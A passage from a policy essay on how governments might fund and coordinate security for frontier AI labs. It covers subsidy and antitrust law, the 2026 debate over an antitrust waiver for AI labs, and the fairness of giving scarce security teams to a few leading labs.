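But the government would probably not have to defend it on those grounds, because the act exempts subsidies given to safeguard national security and, unlike Article 346, does not limit the exemption to arms. Keeping advanced models away from hostile intelligence services fits that purpose about as clearly as any aim in a civilian industry could. The sixth lab could still argue that the real purpose was industrial, especially if ministers had boasted about creating national champions.

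| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check before payment | None, once Congress has appropriated the money | Approval by the Commission | Non-binding advice from the competition authority on the largest subsidies, unless exempt |
| Where the sixth lab would complain | Federal court, or GAO if the deal is a purchase | The Commission or a national court | Competition Appeal Tribunal |
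| Best realistic result | A new decision or a new competition | The five labs repay the money with interest | The tribunal cancels the decision and may order repayment |

The same grant is therefore probably lawful in the United States if Congress appropriates the money, probably lawful in Britain on security grounds, and unlawful in the EU until the Commission approves it. These are predictions, since no court has ruled on a grant like this one.

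### What labs may share about attacks

Public money would not give the five labs any new right to make agreements with each other. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, even though federal officials had known about the scheme and perhaps approved of it. Officials can excuse firms from antitrust law only if Congress has given them that power.

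American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which compares an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. Safety as such does not count as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should not compete on price because cheap engineering was dangerous.

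Sharing news of an attack has rarely been a problem under these rules. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that antitrust should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the government later cited as a ground for withholding its AI framework. Under the act, private firms do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they share signs of an attack, exchange defensive measures or help each other.

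For example, one lab could tell another which servers a foreign hacking group was using and lend it an engineer to find the intruders. If the engineer mentioned that the attack had delayed the next model until May, the act would not protect that part of the conversation. It does not cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans.

The act is also close to expiry. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, returned on 12 November, and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035, as DiMolfetta reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*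 (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. A lapse would not make sharing illegal, but cautious lawyers would have only the 2014 statement to rely on.

How far the act applies to AI is debatable. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes it as a law about traditional cybersecurity that doesn't cover the current risks from AI. This seems right for distillation, which a competitor can carry out through a lab's ordinary service, but less so for a hacker breaking in and copying the weights, since that is a traditional cyberattack even if the weights are unusually valuable.

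Even so, labs are cautious. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information. According to Just Security, he testified that antitrust worries had kept the members from any discussion of how to counter distillation.

### Guidance and formal agreements

The labs have less official guidance than they used to. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement.

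Many of the replies supported protection for security work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. a16z (2026), a venture capital firm that backs many startups, wanted a safe harbour for sharing information about cyberattacks and misuse of AI, but thought that sharing future innovation plans should remain "highly suspect".

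The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) proposed restoring the old safe harbour for competitors with a combined market share of up to 20%. That would help small labs but not the leading ones, whose combined share is far larger. ICLE's separate proposal to protect threat-intelligence sharing would be more useful to the leading labs.

A group of labs can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that the answers often take months, which is too slow during an attack. A few months would matter much less for a four-year plan to build a tamper-resistant chip together. A formal research venture like that could also notify the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts would then judge it under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff could recover only its actual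 losses instead of the usual triple damages.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers more protection, with more supervision. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies that would normally raise antitrust problems, as the Mercatus Center explains. The government must find a threat to the national defence, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would serve the purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence if somebody sues them. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

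This looks like a good fit for a shared security programme among the five labs, because an official in the room can stop a discussion of attackers from turning into a discussion of prices. A separate part of the same act lets the government subsidise or lend to firms that make things needed for national defence. Congress has to renew that part periodically, while the section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date. Using the act for both funding and cooperation would require a separate legal case for each.

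### What stays risky

The greatest antitrust risk labs could take in the name of security is to agree on when to release their models. Just Security gives the example of a lab that restricts a new model to trusted partners so that Chinese developers can't distil it. This achieves little if a rival releases a similar model to everybody, so the labs would have to hold back together. But an agreement between competitors to hold back a product restricts output, and a court might treat it as illegal per se.

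Labs could also violate antitrust law by keeping rivals out of a group that shares warnings about hackers. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a cooperative through which newspapers shared news, because its rules let members block their local competitors from joining. A security group is similar in some ways. The five labs would probably be safe if they admitted anyone who could keep the group's information secret, but they would be in much the same position as the newspapers if they refused the sixth because it was taking their customers. Neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, though this alone doesn't show that the Forum has refused anyone.

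The law on shared facilities is similar. In 1912 the Supreme Court required a group of railroads that controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis to admit other railroads on fair terms. If the five labs jointly owned the only secure data centre in the country, the sixth lab could cite that ruling. Its claim would be weaker if it could build or rent a comparable data centre.

Standards committees also carry antitrust risk. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted by a narrow margin to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though many governments adopted the code. Labs that voted for a security requirement to exclude a cheaper rival could face the argument that their vote wasn't protected either.

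Labs may want to use a shared vetting service to warn each other about an employee who copied files for a foreign government. But if they used the service to agree not to hire each other's engineers, they could face criminal charges, because American prosecutors treat simple no-hire agreements much like price-fixing.

Leading labs also sell in Europe and Britain, which have their own laws against agreements between competitors. An American exemption would not bind authorities there.

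### The waiver dispute of autumn 2026

The argument over a special exemption for AI began with the pace of development, not security. In his September essay calling on leading labs to slow down, Dario Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them with a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

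On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day they appeared, and that a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

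The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to allege more than rivals behaving alike. A judge might conclude that the four executives were debating policy in public, which is lawful, or that one proposed an agreement and the other three accepted it.

The request for a waiver also had opponents in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. The Trump administration called the labs' bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) dismisses the request as a ruse and sets out how to structure safety talks in the meantime. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust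 Debate* that existing law already gives labs more room to coordinate on safety than the waiver debate suggests.

The antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly agreed that no exemption was needed, though many would welcome guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if agencies started weighing safety against competition, they would soon be weighing every other political goal too. The Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't name the experts or give a count of their answers, so the report is useful for its arguments but is weak evidence of how widely experts share them.

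The subscribers' suit shows a weakness in the experts' preference for guidance. As Just Security points out, a statement by federal agencies doesn't prevent private suits or claims under state law. Even if the agencies had published perfect guidance in August, the subscribers could still have sued in September, although a judge might have given the guidance some weight.

### What carries over to security

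Most security cooperation, such as exchanging warnings or paying for research into safer chips, lets labs compete as hard as before, so the objections to a coordinated slowdown have little force against it. The legal case for a broad new exemption is also weaker for this kind of cooperation, because the 2015 act, if Congress renews it, would protect much of what the labs need to exchange.

The overlap arises when labs try to solve the problem Nevo described, that none will pay for heavy security first. If the five labs agreed not to train their next models until all of them had reached SL4, and the slowest needed nine months, their security agreement would also be a nine-month slowdown for customers. A law requiring SL4 would avoid the antitrust problem, because each lab would be following a government requirement rather than an agreement with its competitors.

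A bill before Congress would protect both kinds of cooperation. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed it in July as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the text appears in the same pages of the Congressional Record as *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. Schiff and Banks also introduced a separate bill on 23 July with two members of the House.

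The amendment covers distillation, backdoors and the theft of weights, among other risks. Labs could exchange information or assistance if they acted in good faith and no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange served a purpose other than security. They could also coordinate a delay if they first sent the Attorney General a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, a lab would have to prove that it had met these conditions.

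The amendment expressly rules out price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts in exchanges of information and assistance, but its clause on coordinated delays has no such list. Suppose the five labs notified the Attorney General that they would jointly restrict their new models to trusted partners, and the sixth lab's customers were not among the partners. The sixth lab could argue that the restriction was not exclusively about security, but it could not point to a ban on boycotts. Congress could close this gap by applying the same list to both clauses.

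The Just Security article considers abuse of the bill highly unlikely, partly because the Justice Department could still ask a court to stop harmful conduct, but its authors drew up an earlier version of the proposal and so are not neutral. The exclusive-purpose requirement is a strong safeguard on paper, but a court would have to apply it to companies that nearly always also act for commercial reasons.

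## Arguments for and against singling out a few firms

Governments have a good deal of legal freedom to help some labs and not others, at least in the United States and probably in Britain. There are two arguments for concentrating on the leading labs, one based on the harm a theft would do and the other on winning a contest with China. They are easy to confuse because they currently apply to much the same companies.

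### The argument from harm

The best case for favouring the leaders has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A few labs hold the models most worth stealing.
2. Governments have few people skilled enough to defend those models against the best state attackers.
3. Spreading these people across every lab would protect nobody.
4. Help should therefore follow the harm that a theft would cause.

The NSA has already acted on something like this argument. In September 2024 Kristina Walter, who ran the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that it was forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies". The centre had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity firms, but with AI companies it was "focused on quality over quantity". Walter would not name the companies but said the choice depended on which would have the biggest impact on national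 security.

That test is looser than the one in the argument. The partnerships were meant to help companies disrupt foreign hackers, so a company could qualify as a useful ally even if its weights were not especially dangerous. The agency's AI centre now has a new name, and NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the centre's purpose as secure development and adoption within national security systems and the defence industry. That covers the government's suppliers, which may not be the firms with the most dangerous models.

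The premise that few labs hold valuable models is mostly right about weights. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months in hacking ability, and a spy has little reason to steal a closed model that is worse than one anyone can download for free. The premise is weaker for research methods, because a startup without a leading model may still have found a cheaper way to train one.

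There is strong evidence that defenders are scarce. In January 2022, Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's testing office had found that military red teams, the groups that stage attacks, were "stretched thin by high demand" and could not routinely imitate the most sophisticated states. CISA has since lost nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its staff, though it planned to hire 300 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The President's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million and might lead to 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*). The agency is now spending a year reviewing which services it should offer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

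But the government caused much of this shortage, and Congress could pay for more defenders. The shortage is therefore a good reason to choose carefully among labs this year, but not to plan on a permanent short list.

The weakest of the three premises is that help spread thinly protects nobody. It is plausible against the most capable states. Their espionage organisations have upwards of 1,000 staff, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and a few days of advice would not stop an operation of that size. Thin protection works much better against ordinary criminals. The NSA's free automated tests reached 1,000 small defence contractors in 2025, up from 200 at the launch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA’s Free Cyber Services Program* and SC Media's *Free NSA cyber services program expands* (2025). The tests had found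 50,000 weaknesses, and the firms had dealt with 70% of them. These figures don't show how many attacks the programme prevented, but it very likely protected some firms.

Scarcity can also be an argument against singling out a few firms. IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot to test how easily somebody could plant a backdoor in a lab's models. It argues that top talent is too thinly spread for each lab to build its own defences, so a joint effort should build one set of tools for all of them. This works for anything labs can copy, such as software that checks training data, but each lab's buildings and networks have to be searched separately, so scarcity is still a reason to choose a few firms for that work.

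### Ten teams and ten labs

Suppose a government has ten teams of security experts for a year. Two leading labs need five teams each, because they have many sites and thousands of staff, and eight smaller labs need one each. A lab that gets all the teams it needs is safe, and a lab that gets fewer is no safer than before. A hostile state will steal from every lab that isn't safe. Protecting all ten labs would take 18 teams, so the government has to choose which labs to protect.

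A theft from a smaller lab would cost the country $5 billion. The table shows how much harm each plan would prevent, depending on the cost of a theft from a leading lab.

| Cost of a theft from a leading lab | Five teams to each leading lab | Five teams to one leading lab, one to each of five smaller labs | One team to every lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $200 billion | $125 billion | $40 billion |
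| $20 billion | $40 billion | $45 billion | $40 billion |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $35 billion | $40 billion |

The leading labs should get all ten teams only if a theft from one of them would do more than five times as much harm as a theft from a smaller lab, because each leading lab needs five times as many teams. If it would do between three and five times as much harm, the government should protect one leading lab and five smaller ones. If it would do less than three times as much harm, the government should protect all eight smaller labs. The equal split also protects all eight, but it wastes a team at each leading lab.

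The real ratio could easily be more than five, because stealing the smaller labs' weights would do almost no harm if their models are no better than what anyone can download. It could also be less than five if several labs are within a few weeks of each other.

The result also depends on assuming that partial protection is worthless. Suppose instead that the first team at a leading lab prevents half the expected harm by fixing the worst problems. If a theft there would cost $20 billion, the equal split now prevents $60 billion of harm and is the best plan. If it would cost $100 billion, the leading labs should still get all ten teams.

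Another problem with the argument's conclusion is that help should be allocated according to the harm it would prevent, which may be much less than the harm a theft would cause. Suppose a theft would cost $100 billion, but the private experts a leading lab already employs would prevent four-fifths of that on average. The state teams would then prevent only $20 billion at each leading lab, which moves the government from the top row of the table to the middle one. In an essay for IFP, Nevo recommends state exercises against "strategically important" systems partly because commercial testers cannot replicate them. If so, private experts would probably prevent less than four-fifths of the harm from a state attack, though still some of it.

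Now suppose the thief wants only one good model, rather than every lab's secrets as before, and will stop when it has one. It would prefer a leading lab's model, whose theft would cost the country $100 billion. One smaller lab has a similar model, whose theft would cost $60 billion, and the other seven have nothing the thief wants.

If the government protects both leading labs, the outcome depends on the chance that the thief turns to the smaller lab with the similar model:

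| Chance that the thief turns to the smaller lab | Expected harm that remains | Harm prevented by the ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 billion |
| 50% | $30 billion | $70 billion |
| 100% | $60 billion | $40 billion |

The thief's ability to switch targets makes protecting the leading labs less valuable, but it does not justify an equal split. If the government moved a team from a leading lab to the smaller one, the thief would rob the leading lab instead. Adding an eleventh team would help. If the thief is certain to switch, that team would prevent $60 billion of harm, more than the first ten combined.

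If a government protects only some of the labs with similar models, a foreign intelligence service may switch to the others. A government that takes this risk seriously should treat these labs as a group and be reluctant to leave out the last few. How often a service would switch is uncertain, because a patient one might keep trying to steal from the leading lab, or from both the leader and a less protected lab.

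### The national champion argument

The other argument for favouring leading labs is that the country needs them to beat China. Dorothy Robyn, a former Clinton and Obama administration official, describes a national champion as a company in a strategic sector that advances national interests in return for government support, including protection from domestic competition. She gives Airbus as an example and observes that the US government has avoided the strategy. The Lexington Institute's *Lina Khan's "National Champions" Canard* quotes Robyn in an attack on Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission.

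Khan criticised the idea that America should protect its dominant firms to stay ahead abroad. The Lexington Institute, a think tank, replied that nobody was making this argument. But in the same piece it argued that only major technology companies have the means and incentives to pursue the new generation of technologies, given that one chip factory can cost $20 billion.

Robert Atkinson made the case openly two months later in *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (2024), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that studies technology policy. He argues that the Chinese state backs its firms, while American debt rules out subsidies on that scale, so the United States has to rely on what its companies spend on research. In 2021, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together spent more on research and development than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms. Atkinson says breaking them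 up would weaken the country's best asset. ITIF (2025) repeated the point in October.

This is an argument against antitrust action, and it supports security subsidies less than it might seem to. One of its premises is that the government cannot afford to subsidise much. Atkinson also describes many startups as "sitting ducks" for Chinese predation because they lack scale and substantial funds. If so, a security programme would have some reason to help startups first.

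Khan replied that people should be "very wary of these national champion arguments", Fortune (2024) reported in June. She argued that startups have produced some of the most important breakthroughs, and pointed to the 1956 settlement that made AT&T license its patents. Tom Wheeler, a former communications regulator, had similarly warned in a paper for Brookings (2020) against answering China with national champions like its own.

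Atkinson reads the history of AT&T differently. When AT&T licensed its transistor technology cheaply, foreign companies such as Siemens and Ericsson got it too, and Japanese firms later benefited similarly from patents that RCA had to give away. Both accounts may be right, since the licences could have helped American startups and foreign rivals at once. But theft from an AI lab would help the foreign rival without helping American startups, so Khan's side and Atkinson's both have reason to want to prevent it.

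### Monoculture and dependence

Corrigan's 2025 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is one of the fullest replies to the champion argument. Corrigan grants the argument "some merit", since large firms are better placed to compete abroad and American leadership in AI would almost certainly shrink if they declined. But Corrigan thinks sheltering these firms would make them complacent. AT&T invented the answering machine, then kept it off the market for fear of damaging its own business. American carmakers stopped investing in innovation and lost ground to smaller Japanese cars in the 1970s.

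Corrigan also warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same weaknesses. For years the main American labs had all pursued ever larger language models, and DeepSeek surprised them with a cheaper approach. Dependence on a few suppliers also lets one fault spread widely. In July 2024, a failure at the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies.

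The monoculture warning also applies to security support, though Corrigan does not discuss this. If the government helped three labs build the same kind of vault, a spy who found a way into one could probably get into all three. Giving every lab the same free tools would have the same drawback, and more labs would depend on them. A government could pay for two independent designs, which would cost more, but if one failed, labs using the other would still be protected. The risk of monoculture is therefore a reason to vary the defences, whether support goes to a few labs or to all of them.

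Corrigan had earlier criticised President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in *America goes all-in on Big AI*, published in DefenseScoop. The memorandum told agencies to reduce risks to institutions large enough to develop frontier models. Corrigan took this to mean protecting the largest firms while they built ever larger systems, and argued that it could lock the country into one expensive approach. Large models have kept improving since then, so the approach has held up better than Corrigan expected. The criticism also applies much better to subsidised data centres than to penetration tests, which do little to make large models cheaper to build.

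In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) object to relying on "unregulated national champions". They say this idea assumes that monopolies innovate better than competitive markets and that American companies act in the national interest. They dispute the first assumption by pointing out that AT&T funded its famous laboratory from government-regulated profits, and the second by pointing out that several big technology companies operate in China or depend on it for manufacturing.

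Sitaraman and Pascal also worry about the government depending on a few AI companies. Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network gave him influence over the war in Ukraine, and AI companies could gain similar influence over a government that relies on them. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build its own data centres and models. They would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities, barring them from favouring some customers over others, and would separate the ownership of chips, cloud computing and models.

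Even with a public lab, the government would still have to choose whom to protect. If the public lab built a frontier model, it would be an eleventh lab in the thought experiment, with a strong claim on five of the ten teams. Sitaraman and Pascal answer part of this objection by noting that the government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets. But the private labs need some of the same people who have that experience.

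Sitaraman and Pascal use "unregulated" to mean free of rules about market structure, so they are mainly arguing against immunity from antitrust and similar laws. A government could send a hacking team to test Google's defences while suing Google for monopolising a market. It is consistent to accept the argument from harm and reject the champion argument.

The two arguments also lead to different decisions when a lab falls behind or is foreign-owned. If a leading American lab fell a year behind its rivals, the argument from harm would justify withdrawing the government's security teams once the lab had little worth stealing, whereas under the champion argument the government might give it more help to catch up. If a French company trained a frontier model in Texas, the theft of that model would be as harmful as the theft of an American company's, but no one would call the company an American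 champion. Officials who say they base protection on harm but don't protect the French company are probably using another criterion.

### Objections from fairness

Concentrating help on a few firms may be unfair even if it prevents the most harm. There are three complaints about fairness, and a policy could answer one without answering the others.

Singling out a few firms can be unfair to labs with the same need for help. If two labs have equally dangerous models and equally weak defences, but the government has enough teams for only one, the other misses out despite having done nothing to deserve less. Fair selection procedures would soften this complaint, but one lab would still go without.

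One objection is that the government would be subsidizing the leading labs, which are among the most valuable companies in the world. The stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. If the government spent $100 million a year on defending Anthropic's models, that would be less than 0.01% of that value. Taxpayers with much less money might reasonably ask why Anthropic doesn't pay.

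Government-funded security for a few labs can compound their advantage. A lab gets this help because it has a valuable model, which it has partly because it started early or had rich backers. If the help then keeps the lab ahead, it will qualify again next year.

One reply to all three is that the government owes protection to the people a theft would hurt, not to the firm. Police guard a bank to protect its depositors and bystanders. The shareholders benefit too, but few people would call the protection a subsidy. Police also spend more time outside a large bank than outside a corner shop, and the shopkeeper has little reason to complain.

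### Where the comparison with a bank fails

The reply is a good answer to the objection about unequal treatment when the harm differs. A theft from a leading lab may endanger more people than a theft from a smaller one, and giving the leading lab more help for that reason counts each person equally. When the harm is the same, the reply gives no reason to prefer either lab, because the potential victims have equal claims, and a coin toss would at least give them equal chances of protection.

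Police patrol the bank more often than the shop, but they still come when the shopkeeper calls. The comparison therefore supports extra protection for some labs but doesn't justify excluding the rest. A programme that served only four labs would be more like a police force that answered only the bank's calls. To fit the comparison, a government would need to give every lab a basic service, such as threat warnings and automated tests, and provide the scarce teams as an extra.

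The objection that rich firms should pay for their own security doesn't hold for protection that only a state can provide, such as counter-espionage. Taxpayers who fund counter-espionage at Anthropic are protecting themselves, and the company's wealth doesn't make them any less exposed. But banks pay for their own vaults and guards, and by the same reasoning a lab worth over a trillion dollars should pay for its own locks, cameras and private testers.

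A lab also differs from a bank because it creates the thing that has to be protected. The money in a bank would exist anyway, but a lab builds a model that could hurt strangers if stolen, and expects to profit from it. In this respect a lab is more like a chemical plant, and society expects the owner of a chemical plant to pay for its security.

How much a lab should pay depends on the principle used to divide the cost. Suppose a security measure costs $500 million, and the lab would bear a tenth of the harm from a theft. If those who benefit should pay, the lab owes $50 million and the public owes $450 million. If whoever creates a danger should pay, the lab owes all of it. Charging the lab the full amount seems too harsh when the harm comes from a crime by a foreign state, but charging it only a tenth seems too generous to a company that chose to build the model. A reasonable compromise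 is for labs to pay for whatever security they could buy themselves, and for the public to pay at least part of the cost of the rest.

The reply is least convincing about compounding advantage. Police protect a bank regardless of how it got its money, and an agency deciding where to send a team this week should likewise ignore how a lab got its lead. But all banks have police protection, so it gives none of them much advantage over the others. A lab with exclusive protection might gain on its rivals, though probably not by much from tests and briefings alone. The advantage compounds only if the help continues, so the agency should base each year's choice on how much harm a theft would do that year, and never on which labs had teams before.

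Leaving the leading lab unguarded would not help its rivals much. A smaller lab would be safer only if the security team went there instead, and if the team prevented less harm there, the public would be less safe for the sake of fairness between companies. It would be better to help smaller labs in ways that take nothing from the most dangerous sites, such as providing free research and tools.

### Charging for the service

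The NSA's security services are free to defence contractors, but a government could charge AI labs for similar help. If a team costs $20 million a year, a leading lab with annual revenue of $40 billion would pay $100 million for five teams, or 0.25% of its revenue. At that price taxpayers would not be subsidising a rich company, although the lab would still be getting a service that nobody else sells.

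The other two complaints would remain. A lab that offered to pay and still got no team would have as much reason as before to complain of unequal treatment. Compounding advantage might get worse, because the leading labs can always afford the fee, while a new lab with revenue of $1 billion would spend 2% of that revenue on a single team.

Selling the teams at a market price would also send them to the wrong labs. Suppose a theft from a small lab would cost the public $60 billion but the lab only $10 million, because it has few customers to lose. The lab would not pay $20 million for a team. In an auction, the teams would go to the labs with the most to lose, and the people at risk from the small lab's model would not be bidding.

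A fee based on revenue would do better. If each of the two leading labs paid 0.45% of its revenue, the government would collect $360 million a year, enough for all 18 teams at $20 million each. Every lab could then have teams, and the smaller labs would pay nothing. Each leading lab would pay $80 million more than its own teams cost, so it might refuse if the scheme were voluntary. Congress would also have to let the agency keep the fees. The hardest part would be finding eight more teams with the right skills, which could take years however much the labs paid.
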